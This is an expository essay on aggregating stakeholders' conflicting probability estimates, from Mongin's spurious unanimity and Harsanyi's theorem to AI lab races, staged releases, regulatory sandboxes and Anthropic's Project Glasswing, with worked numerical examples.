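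Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that an outside observer should care about people's reasons as well as their preferences. If their reasons contradict each other, the observer cannot accept all of them, so their agreement should not count. One of Mongin's examples is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat this as a reason to fund it. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

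Opposite values can produce spurious unanimity even when everyone agrees on the facts. In another version of the story, everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want the old ways gone and would rather the poor stayed poor, while sentimentalists want the reverse. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. The belief-neutral criterion cannot detect this conflict because there is only one belief to test.

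Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement. They do not argue for banning it, and Mongin does not conclude that the observer should oppose what everyone wants. The belief-neutral criterion goes further, since the duel is worse than no duel under every belief if the two men count equally. One man's welfare would have to count more than 41 times as much as the other's before any mixture of their beliefs favoured the duel.

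### Adding up when everyone agrees on the odds

The criterion relies on adding up people's welfare, and the best-known argument for doing so comes from a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that everyone, including a social planner, maximises expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Under these assumptions, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

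Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 units of utility and Bill none, and another gives Bill 10 and Ann none. Tossing a coin between the policies gives each person an expected 5. A planner who maximises expected utility must value the coin toss halfway between the two policies. If a third policy gives Ann and Bill 5 each for certain, they are indifferent between it and the coin toss, so the planner must value it at the halfway point as well. The same reasoning works for any other odds, so the planner must add up utilities with fixed weights. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine those weights.

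### Why different probabilities break the sum

In 1995 Mongin proved that Harsanyi's result fails when people assign different probabilities. The company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the regulator that puts it at 5% can illustrate a simplified version of the problem. Suppose the company can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a catastrophe. It wants the ticket at any price below one cent and refuses it at any price above. If nobody else cares whether the company holds the ticket, the Pareto principle requires the planner to agree with the company at every price. A planner who gives the company's welfare any weight can do this only by also putting the probability at 1%. A similar ticket for the regulator requires the planner to put it at 5%.

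The planner can avoid this problem by giving either the company or the regulator no weight, which makes the other what theorists call a dictator. A stronger form of the Pareto principle rules out this solution and leaves no consistent ranking, because it requires the planner to side with anyone who has a preference when everyone else is indifferent.

Even a small disagreement is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a wheel lands on green 51.5% of the time, and the company and the regulator can bet on whether it lands on green and the release causes no catastrophe. The company puts the probability of this at 0.99 × 51.5%, or 51.0%, and the regulator at 0.95 × 51.5%, or 48.9%. One estimate is above 50% and the other is below, so both would be happy to bet against each other at even odds. Mongin shows that one can construct such cases whenever two people have different probabilities and rank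 some pair of outcomes oppositely.

### The case for averaging beliefs

According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping the planner consistent and giving up the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep part of the principle. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes, and they require the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. The duel is not a lottery in this sense, so the planner does not have to follow the men's wish to fight.

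This restricted principle holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, with the same weights for every event. The condition on probabilities is surprising, because the principle applies only to options whose probabilities nobody disputes. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance of happening. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the planner must be indifferent too, and must therefore also give the event a 50% chance. The proof then extends this to disputed events, using the fact that the probabilities of separate events add up.

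The weights must sum to one, but the theorem alone allows negative weights. A weight of 2 on the regulator's 5% and −1 on the company's 1% gives 9%, which is higher than anyone's estimate. To rule this out, one can also require the planner to consider one event more likely than another whenever everyone else does.

With that addition, the theorem partly supports testing all the mixtures. Every planner who satisfies the conditions uses one of these mixtures as their belief, so if one option is better under every mixture, all these planners will prefer it, as long as they weigh people's welfare in the same way. But a planner with a single mixture always reaches a decision, so the theorem doesn't explain why a planner should stop when the mixtures rank the options differently. The reason to stop is that nobody has shown which weights are right.

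*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives conditions that lead a planner to use a plain average of everyone's beliefs. Among other things, the planner must treat everyone alike and let a newcomer break a tie when the newcomer's beliefs make no difference to the options. In the release example, using the average means holding the model back.

A planner can also keep the full Pareto principle and give up some consistency. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, ranks options by multiplying people's expected utilities, each measured from that person's worst outcome. In the duel, dying counts as 0, calling it off as 5 and winning as 6. Fighting is worth 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 to each man, and 5.1 × 5.1 is more than 5 × 5, so fighting ranks higher. Sprumont defends this approach with Duffie's point that people's choices may not reveal how likely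 they think an event is. That is a good reason to ask stakeholders for their estimates directly, but it doesn't help two duellists who both sincerely expect to win.

A more damaging objection to averaging is that people may have different evidence. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, imagine that Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities for three possible states: 49% for *r*, 2% for *s* and 49% for *t*. Ann privately learns that *t* is false, and Bob privately learns that *r* is false. The probability of *s* is now about 4% for each of them and under every mixture of their beliefs. But if what they learned is true, *s* is certain. An option that pays 100 unless *s* is true looks excellent to both of them and under every mixture, but it will pay nothing.

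The planner could have avoided this mistake. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that anyone who knows the individuals' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle can also work out what they have privately learned. Here, the planner could have inferred the answer from the zero probabilities that Ann gives *t* and Bob gives *r*. Stakeholders in a release should therefore share their evidence before anyone mixes their estimates.

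### Two labs that both expect to win

Two AI labs are deciding whether to race to build a powerful new system. The winner will get a prize worth 100, and racing will cost each lab 25. If they don't race, they will split the prize and get 50 each. Each lab thinks it has a 0.8 probability of winning, so it expects 0.8 × 100 − 25 = 55 from racing and prefers to race.

| Probability that Lab A wins | Lab A's expected gain from racing | Lab B's expected gain from racing | Total with a race | Total without a race |
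|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Lab A's belief) | 55 | −5 | 50 | 100 |
| 50% (equal mixture) | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 20% (Lab B's belief) | −5 | 55 | 50 | 100 |

The race halves the total under every mixture, so the criterion favours not racing unless one lab's welfare counts more than 11 times as much as the other's. The version without welfare weights also rejects the race, for the same reason it rejects the pillow bet. Under Lab A's belief, for example, both labs would do better to skip the race and split the prize 80 to 20.

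Labs can also race without being overconfident. If each lab put its chances at 50%, it would expect only 25 from racing and would prefer not to race, but it might do so anyway for fear that the other would. Both labs would then sign a binding agreement, which the ordinary Pareto principle already favours. When each lab puts its chances at 80%, neither wants to share the prize equally, so showing that the race is wasteful requires the belief-neutral criterion.

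The example leaves out the risk of disaster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the system's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

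Suppose racing adds *d* to the probability of a disaster in which society loses 1,000. The total value of the race falls from 50 to 50 − 1,000*d*. Racing was already worse than not racing when *d* was zero, so people who put the added risk at 0.01% and people who put it at 10% can agree that not racing is better. This is an advantage over the usual release decision, in which the disputed probability determines whether there is a gain or a loss.

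The labs' estimates of the risk may still affect whether they race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can either stay within a rising safety threshold or race past it and risk a disaster that hurts both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model of this kind, in which low risk sustains endless racing and high risk rules it out.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the market is above a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains this in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* by noting that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar result the cancellation effect, because the loss from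 a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision. So correcting the labs' overconfidence might not be enough to stop them from racing.

It is less clear which policy would stop a race safely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. They also find that fewer competitors can reduce the risk, and that more resources per firm can raise or lower it, depending on the size of the market. But Polborn (2025) finds, in an earlier model, that additional players make everyone less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, while the chance to learn from a rival's experience can make them wait too long. People could therefore agree that a race is harmful and still disagree about whether a merger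 would help.

### Fear of a more dangerous rival

The case against racing depends on what happens if the labs hold back. Suppose Lab A believes that a more dangerous rival might then win, which would leave society 200 worse off than if the two labs shared the prize. Racing keeps the rival out. If *r* is the probability that the rival wins when the labs hold back, holding back has a total expected value of 100 − 200*r*, while racing is still worth 50. Racing is therefore better when *r* is above 25%.

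Lab A puts *r* at 40%, so it values not racing at 20. Lab B puts *r* at 10%, so it values not racing at 80. Racing is better under any mixture of the two beliefs that gives Lab A's more than half the weight, and worse under any that gives it less, so there is no verdict. As with the poisonous pillow, the parties now disagree about whether there is any loss, and their confidence about beating each other is no longer enough to produce a verdict.

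The fear may be sincere and reasonable. Polborn recalls the American and German nuclear projects in 1942, when whoever built a working bomb first would probably have had a decisive advantage in the war. But a lab that wants to race has a motive to exaggerate the danger from its rivals. Before adding such a belief to the set, a regulator should ask for evidence about the rival and whether racing would keep the rival out. If the rival responded by speeding up, the argument for racing would be much weaker.

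### A disaster that needs two failures

Mixing beliefs can also go wrong if the probability of each event is mixed separately. Suppose attackers can use an AI model to bring down a power grid only if both the model's safeguards and the grid's defences fail. The grid operator puts the chance of the safeguards failing at 50% and of the defences failing at 1%. The AI company puts these chances at 1% and 50% respectively. Both treat the two failures as independent, so both put the chance of disaster at 0.5%.

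| Method | Safeguards fail | Defences fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator's belief | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| AI company's belief | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Equal mixture of the joint beliefs | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0.5% |
| Average each failure, then multiply | 25.5% | 25.5% | about 6.5% |

Any mixture of the two joint beliefs also gives 0.5%, because both beliefs give 0.5%. Averaging the probability of each failure separately gives 25.5% for each, and multiplying those averages gives 6.5%, which is 13 times as high. With a benefit of $10 billion and a loss of $400 billion, releasing the model is worth $8 billion at 0.5% and −$16 billion at 6.5%.

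Multiplying the two failure probabilities is a mistake because the failures are not independent under the equal mixture. A safeguard failure is evidence that the grid operator was right, and the operator thinks the defences are strong. The chance that the defences fail therefore drops from 25.5% to about 2% once the safeguards have failed. The belief-neutral criterion requires mixtures of whole probability distributions, so it uses 0.5% as the chance that both fail and favours release.

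But the agreement on 0.5% is suspicious, because the two parties reach it for opposite reasons, each thinking the other's system is the weak point. The chance of disaster is 50% × 50%, or 25%, if both are right about the other's system, and 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, if both are right about their own. Neither number is a mixture of their beliefs. Restricting the Pareto principle to agreed probabilities does not help, since everyone agrees on the probability of disaster and the release counts as a lottery.

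A careful planner would ask the parties why they trust one system and not the other. The truth may be closer to 0.01% if each party knows its own system best, or to 25% if each overlooks its own system's faults. A planner who can't tell could add both combinations to the set of reasonable beliefs, as Brunnermeier and colleagues allow when there is good reason to think the truth lies outside the mixtures. There would then be no verdict, which seems better than a confident approval based on 0.5%.

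### When each stakeholder has a range

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) allows each stakeholder a range of probabilities instead of the single probability used so far. In the paper's example, the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. Each government clearly prefers one policy to another only if the first is better under every probability in that government's range.

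If the European planner must respect every clear preference that both governments share, and gives weight to both, it may use only probabilities that both find plausible, here 40% to 50%. If it must respect shared preferences only where the governments also value the possible outcomes in the same way, it may use any mixture of their beliefs, here 10% to 60%. The belief-neutral criterion is the special case of this weaker rule in which each person has a single probability and the planner uses every mixture. Danan and colleagues let the planner use all the mixtures or only some, and a planner that uses fewer will reach more verdicts.

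The difference could determine whether a system is released. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe between 0.5% and 3%, a regulator puts it between 2% and 8%, and the break-even probability is 4%. The overlap runs from 2% to 3%, so release is better under every belief the two share. The mixtures run from 0.5% to 8%, on both sides of break-even, so they don't settle the question. But relying on the overlap rewards overconfidence. If the company insisted that the probability was exactly 2%, the planner would have to use 2% as well, and the regulator's uncertainty would not affect the decision.

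The overlap is also fragile. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) allows people to find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. The planner must then ignore somebody unless everyone considers the same probability distribution most plausible, so even a slight difference brings back Mongin's impossibility.

Danan and colleagues also show that a planner who wants a complete and consistent ranking must in effect choose how cautious to be about each option. One simple rule gives weight *a* to an option's lowest expected value and 1 − *a* to its highest. In the original release example, those values are −$10 billion and +$6 billion, so the planner would release the model only if *a* were below 37.5%. The rule always produces a decision, but it replaces the dispute over probabilities with one over how cautious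 to be.

### A planner who distrusts every estimate

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers a planner who fears that all the stakeholders' beliefs are somewhat wrong. She imagines that an opponent will choose a probability distribution *p* that makes her policy look bad, but will pay a penalty for moving away from the beliefs she finds plausible. She values a policy *f* at

*V*(*f*) = the minimum over *p* of {*E*ₚ[*u*(*f*)] + λ × *D*(*p*, *Q*)},

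where *Q* is her set of plausible beliefs and *D* is the distance from *p* to the nearest of them. (The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) A smaller λ means more distrust.

Suppose utility is measured in billions of dollars, λ is 400, and the release has a benefit of $10 billion and a loss of $400 billion. At the company's estimate of 1%, this planner values the release at about $3.2 billion instead of $6 billion. At the regulator's 5%, she values it at about −$23 billion instead of −$10 billion. Her distrust lowers the break-even probability from 2.5% to about 1.5%.

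Mudekereza then lets the planner choose *Q* from all the mixtures to maximize welfare under her best policy. The planner always chooses a single belief held by one of the individuals. A larger set can only lower her valuation, because it gives the opponent more beliefs to choose from, and a mixture never does better than the best belief in it. Mudekereza finds that the planner can average beliefs again if people have different tastes and share at least one plausible belief, but only with further restrictions on their ranges.

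This result depends heavily on how the planner chooses her belief. In the release example, she compares $3.2 billion under the company's belief with zero under the regulator's, since at 5% she would hold the model back. She adopts the company's estimate and releases the model. Although she evaluates the policy cautiously, she does so using the belief that gives the highest value, which is a poor rule for a regulator. Mudekereza also shows that if the planner has to use all the mixtures, her valuations are the same as if she used only the stakeholders' own beliefs. The release is then worth −$23 billion to her, and she holds the model back.

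## Staged release: a regulator and a developer who disagree

So far, the planner could only release a model or hold it back. A third option is staged release, in which a developer first releases the model to a limited group, and wider release depends on the results. Regulators sometimes organise such trials as regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product on a limited number of users under supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. A trial is attractive when people disagree about a risk, because they can agree to run it while expecting different results.

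### A model with two periods

Guerreiro and colleagues model *N* identical households and one developer that has already built an AI system. In period one, the developer can sell licences to every household or only to some. In period two, after any results are known, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the system.

A household that uses the system gets a benefit *u*. The system may also harm its own user, for instance by manipulating them into bad decisions, and *i* is the expected size of this internal harm. Households take this harm into account, so they will pay at most *u* − *i*, and the developer charges exactly that. Each licence also does an expected external harm *e* to every household, whether or not that household bought one, so the total expected harm to all *N* households is *N* × *e* per licence. The developer's own expected harm from each licence is χ × *e*, where χ is 0 if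 the harm doesn't affect the developer and 1 if it affects the developer as much as a household.

A licence is therefore worth *u* − *i* − (*N* + χ)*e* to society. The planner should release the system to everyone in period one if this is not negative, which means that

*e* ≤ (*u* − *i*)/(*N* + χ).

The right-hand side is the break-even level of expected harm, analogous to the earlier break-even probability. With *u* = 10, *i* = 2, *N* = 100 and χ = 1, it is 8/101, or about 0.079. An unregulated developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it releases the system to everyone as long as *e* is at most 8, which is 101 times the planner's limit.

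Suppose society, including the regulator, expects *e* to be 0.10, while the developer expects 0.02. Both agree on the internal harm. A licence is then worth 8 − 101 × 0.10 = −2.1 by society's estimate and 8 − 101 × 0.02 = +5.98 by the developer's. In the model, neither side changes its mind just because the other disagrees.

To see what a trial adds, suppose the system is either harmless (*e* = 0) or harmful (*e* = 0.5). Society thinks it has a 20% chance of being harmful and the developer thinks 4%, which gives the averages for *e* of 0.10 and 0.02. A licence is worth 8 if the system is harmless and −42.5 if it is harmful.

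In the model, a trial with *m* users yields information with probability (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes information certain. The exponent α is below 1, so the first few users add the most. Suppose that κ is 10 and that, unlike in the paper, the information settles whether the system is harmful. By society's estimate, a trial with ten households has an expected loss of 21 in period one. There is an 80% chance that the system turns out to be harmless, in which case releasing it to everyone in period two is worth 800. If it turns out to be harmful, the developer withdraws it and period two is worth nothing, so the expected value of period two is 640. An eleventh household would add expected harm but no information, so the planner stops at ten.

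### Why taxes fail and approval works

A regulator could collect the textbook tax on externalities after the fact, by charging the developer for the harm that actually occurs, much as a court awards damages. If everybody had the same beliefs, this would work perfectly, because the developer's expected profit from a licence would equal the licence's value to society. But the optimistic developer expects to pay only 100 × 0.02 = 2 per licence, when society expects it to pay 10. After the tax and its own small share of the harm, it expects to keep 5.98 and releases the system to everyone. The tax makes the developer count everyone's losses, but it still thinks those losses will be small. (A firm that cannot pay for a large disaster has even less reason to worry.)

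The regulator could instead charge in advance based on its own estimate of the harm, which is 10 per licence. That is enough to stop an immediate full release in the example. To match the planner's choices exactly, the tax needs two corrections. The first adds 0.08, because the developer underestimates the harm to itself. The second is needed because the developer overestimates the value of a trial. It thinks the system has a 96% chance of passing, so it expects 768 from period two instead of 640, and it will generally want a larger trial than is best for society.

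Both corrections depend on the developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because the tax is higher for optimists and every developer therefore has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. If the regulator sets one rate for all developers, the more optimistic ones will run trials that are too large and the more pessimistic ones will run trials that are too small.

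Guerreiro and colleagues show that required testing followed by an approval decision avoids the problem. The regulator limits the developer to ten licences in period one, then permits or forbids general release in period two depending on the results. Any developer at least as optimistic as society wants to sell at least ten licences, so each sells exactly ten, and the regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm. A tax that confiscated all the revenue of a developer that sold any other number could produce the same result, but it would in effect be a quota.

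The result is limited because a cap can't make a developer release a system when the developer is more worried than the regulator, and approval doesn't control what gets built. In a 2024 version of the model, Guerreiro and colleagues also let the developer choose how innovative to make the system, and testing and approval no longer guaranteed an efficient outcome.

### Testing the model under every belief

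Guerreiro and colleagues define an optimal policy by society's beliefs. The belief-neutral criterion would use every mixture of society's belief and the developer's. If the developer's belief has weight *w*, the expected harm is 0.10 − 0.08*w*, which is below the limit of 0.079 only if *w* is above about 0.26. In a single-period analysis, the belief-neutral criterion therefore gives no verdict on releasing the system to everyone.

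Every release the planner approves also passes the criterion. Society is the most pessimistic party in the model, so a release that passes under its belief passes under every mixture of beliefs. But if even one developer expects no external harm, which the paper allows, the criterion gives no verdict on any release the planner refuses, because a licence is worth 8 under that developer's belief, whatever the others believe.

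The criterion is more useful when a trial is one of the options. The table shows totals for the two periods, weighted equally, on the assumption that the developer withdraws a system that turns out to be harmful.

| Option | Value by society's belief | Value by the developer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Trial with 10 households, then decide | 619 | 828 |
| Release to all 100 households, then decide | 430 | 1,366 |

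The trial is better than never releasing under both beliefs, and so under every mixture of them. The criterion can therefore rule out a permanent refusal, even though it couldn't settle the one-period question. Immediate full release also beats never releasing, because here the developer can still withdraw the system after one bad period. The criterion doesn't settle whether the other 90 households should wait. Making them wait produces a gain of 189 if society is right and a loss of 538 if the developer is right. Waiting is better only if the developer's belief has a weight below 0.26, the same threshold as before.

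This also qualifies the case against taxes. A tax on actual harm leads to immediate full release, whereas the approval policy leads to the trial, so the criterion doesn't rank the two policies either. Approval is better when judged by society's beliefs. A reasonable argument for using those beliefs is that households bear 100 of every 101 units of harm, but bearing the harm doesn't make their estimate of it more accurate.

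### What a trial does to disagreement

Few real trials settle whether a system is dangerous. Suppose instead that a harmful system has only a 50% chance of showing its harm during the trial, while a harmless one never shows any. If the trial goes well, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, reduces society's 20% to

0.2 × 0.5/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11.1%.

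If the trial shows no harm, the developer's probability that the system is harmful falls from 4% to 2.0%. The expected harms are then about 0.056 for the regulator and 0.010 for the developer. Both are below the limit of 0.079, so full release passes under every mixture. If the trial shows harm, both parties become certain that the system is harmful, and withdrawal is better under every mixture. Either result therefore gives a verdict, which was not possible before the trial. In this example, full release would pass after a trial that showed no harm even if the trial had only a 25% chance of detecting a harmful system.

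A regulator who uses mixtures might wonder whether to mix the beliefs first and then update, or the other way round. An equal mixture before the trial gives a 12% chance that the system is harmful, and updating it after a good result gives 6.4%. This is still a mixture of 11.1% and 2.0%, but the developer's weight in it has risen from 50% to 52%. In general, a weight of *w* on the developer's belief becomes

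*w*′ = *wD*/(*wD* + (1 − *w*)*S*),

where *D* and *S* are the probabilities that the developer and society gave in advance to the result that occurred. Here they are 98% and 90%, so the weight shifts slightly towards the developer, who was more confident of a good result. As *w* runs from 0 to 1, so does *w*′. Updating all the mixtures therefore gives exactly the mixtures of the updated beliefs, and the regulator can simply ask each stakeholder for a revised estimate and test the new extremes. A planner who uses a fixed average has to be more careful. Averaging the two revised estimates equally gives 6.6%, which contradicts her own earlier belief.

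The formula also affects a developer who gives harm a probability of zero. If the trial shows harm, *D* is zero, and the weight on the developer's belief falls to zero in every mixture that gave society's belief any weight. Bayes' rule can't revise the developer's own belief, because the rule is undefined for an event given zero probability. The harm gives the planner independent evidence for dropping that belief, as Brunnermeier and colleagues allow, and the developer can no longer block a refusal.

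A trial can lead both parties to favour the same decision even if it drives their estimates further apart. Suppose that a harmless system has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. After an alarm, society's estimate of the chance that the system is harmful rises from 20% to 56%, and the developer's rises from 4% to 17%. The gap between them grows from 16 percentage points to about 38, but both now favour withdrawal because a licence breaks even when the chance of harm is about 16%. Evidence that everyone interprets in the same way multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, here five, so society's odds are still six times the developer's.

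This requires the parties to agree on how informative the trial is. If the developer thinks that 40% of harmless systems would raise an alarm, an alarm raises its estimate only to 5%, and there is again no verdict. It would be sensible to agree on how to interpret the results before the trial starts, when neither side knows which interpretation will favor it.

### Disasters too rare to show up

Trials are much less useful for tail events. Suppose that each user independently has a small probability *r* of causing a disaster. The probability that a trial with *n* users has no disasters is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on *r*, with 95% confidence, when no disaster occurs. For a trial with 1,000 users, that limit is 0.3%. At that rate, a million users would cause about 3,000 disasters.

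A trial large enough to reassure the regulator would have to be much larger than the general release it was meant to inform. Suppose the release will reach *M* users, and the regulator wants to show that the chance of any disaster among them is below 2.5%, the break-even probability in the original example. The rate per user must then be below about 0.025/*M*, and showing this takes a trial with 3*M*/0.025 users, or 120 times as many as the release. Even this assumes that users are independent, and in practice one newly discovered way around the safeguards could spread to thousands of them at once.

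Starting from the stakeholders' own probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The company and the regulator put the chance of a $400 billion catastrophe at 1% and 5%. Suppose these are their estimates of the chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per user of causing the catastrophe, so a general release of a dangerous model would almost certainly cause it. A clean trial with 100 users lowers the regulator's estimate only to 4.95%. Reaching the break-even point of 2.5% would take about 7,200 users. But by the regulator's own estimate, a trial of that size has a 2.6% chance of causing the catastrophe itself, and there is a 2.4% chance that the general release would cause it afterwards. The total is still 5%, so the trial only moves part of the risk earlier.

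In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the planner always runs at least a small trial of a risky system that she can later withdraw, however dangerous it might be. She does so because the first few testers are so informative. This makes sense if harm is proportional to the number of users, as the model assumes, but much less sense if one user could cause the entire loss.

A trial can still help if it tracks something more common than the disaster, such as near misses or the abilities an attacker would need. If there were 100 near misses for every disaster, a trial with no near misses would put an upper limit on the disaster rate 100 times lower than a trial that only counted disasters. But somebody would have to estimate that ratio without having seen a disaster, and the stakeholders could easily disagree about it as much as about the original risk.

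### When nobody can undo the release

Testing is also pointless if nobody can act on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which period two has no weight. The regulator then allows systems that pass the condition for full release and forbids the rest, so the belief-neutral criterion again gives no verdict in the example. This case fits a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are likely to leak, because releasing it to ten people could amount to releasing it to everyone. A model that runs only on the developer's computers is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it switched off two such models in June 2026, but withdrawing a model does not undo harm it has already done.

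Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a case in between. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. People learn about the risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers their estimate of its probability, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

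In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more delay partly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

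These timetables depend heavily on the starting belief. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to 20% to cover lesser disasters. A planner who started at 20% would need 31 years without a disaster to get down to 5%. A regulator and a developer that far apart would disagree about adoption for decades, even if they watched the same events and updated in the same way.

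Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces waiting with learning by doing, in which harm can come to light only if people use the technology. This favours faster adoption when it is reversible. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful technology does damage of 5, and that the next period counts for 0.9 as much as this one. Without learning, a planner should adopt the technology if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%. If one period of full adoption reveals the truth, she should adopt it at any probability up to about 32%, because she can stop after one bad period. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints the formula for this limit with a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the model imply a plus.)

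When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn can bring the choices of people who disagree closer together. Gans assumes that the planner can't undo what she adopts in period one, but can still decide about the rest. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 15% would adopt the technology fully if she couldn't learn anything, and one who puts it at 22% would not adopt it at all. If adoption brings information, the optimist should cut back to 73% to limit how much of a harmful technology she could be stuck with, and the pessimist should go up to 44% in order to learn. They still disagree, but both now want a partial release, and a compromise between 44% and 73% is easier to imagine than one between no adoption and full adoption.

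Which of these papers applies to AI depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model can write working attack code before releasing it, but it can't easily find out how millions of students will change their habits once they have the model. Learning by doing runs into the problem of rare events again with catastrophes, since early adopters may have to suffer the disaster before anyone learns about it.

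### Quotas for a developer who knows more

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the results of a trial. In practice, the developer may learn things it doesn't share. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast it will learn it, or whether it can learn anything. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all these possibilities.

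They propose a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax up to a hard quota, and a complete stop at the quota. Because development below the quota carries no extra tax, the developer's choices depend on what it learns about the technology, and if it finds the risk alarming enough to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. The hard quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer becomes confident enough to continue as time passes without a disaster, although a regulator with the same belief would stop. In the earlier example, this happens whenever the expected harm lies between 0.079 and 8. They point out that this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. Without a hard quota, the regulator's worst-case losses can be unlimited.

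If the regulator is learning too, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that it should raise or lower the quota as its own belief changes, and ignore the developer's claims of growing confidence. Their model assumes that the developer and the regulator start with the same belief, so it doesn't address the disagreement between 0.02 and 0.10. A regulator using the belief-neutral criterion could also adjust the quota, raising it only when the larger release passes under the most pessimistic revised estimate. That would protect the public well, but one pessimist who never revised their estimate could stop the quota from rising.

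The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as close to their own policy, whereas the United States has relied more on making companies pay for harm afterwards. They think the American approach suits cases where developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risk.

### Project Glasswing

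The best-known staged release of an AI model so far was the developer's own decision. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the project as precisely the kind of limited release that their model predicts. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that a firm would hold back to learn about risks to society.

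Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a different reason, presenting the project as a way to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to release models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses, and it intended to try new safeguards on a less risky model first.

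The model also does not easily explain why a company would hold back voluntarily. With the numbers used above, an unregulated developer runs a limited trial only if it expects that a licence would cause each household more than 8 units of harm, about 100 times the planner's limit. Anthropic may have expected very serious harm, but more plausibly it gave more weight to harm to other people than the model allows, or worried about its reputation and how governments would react.

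Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with the model by early June. Anthropic also reported that, in a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model identified an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. These counts show how much damage an attacker with the same model could do, but they are much weaker evidence of how many attackers would get past the safeguards after a general release.

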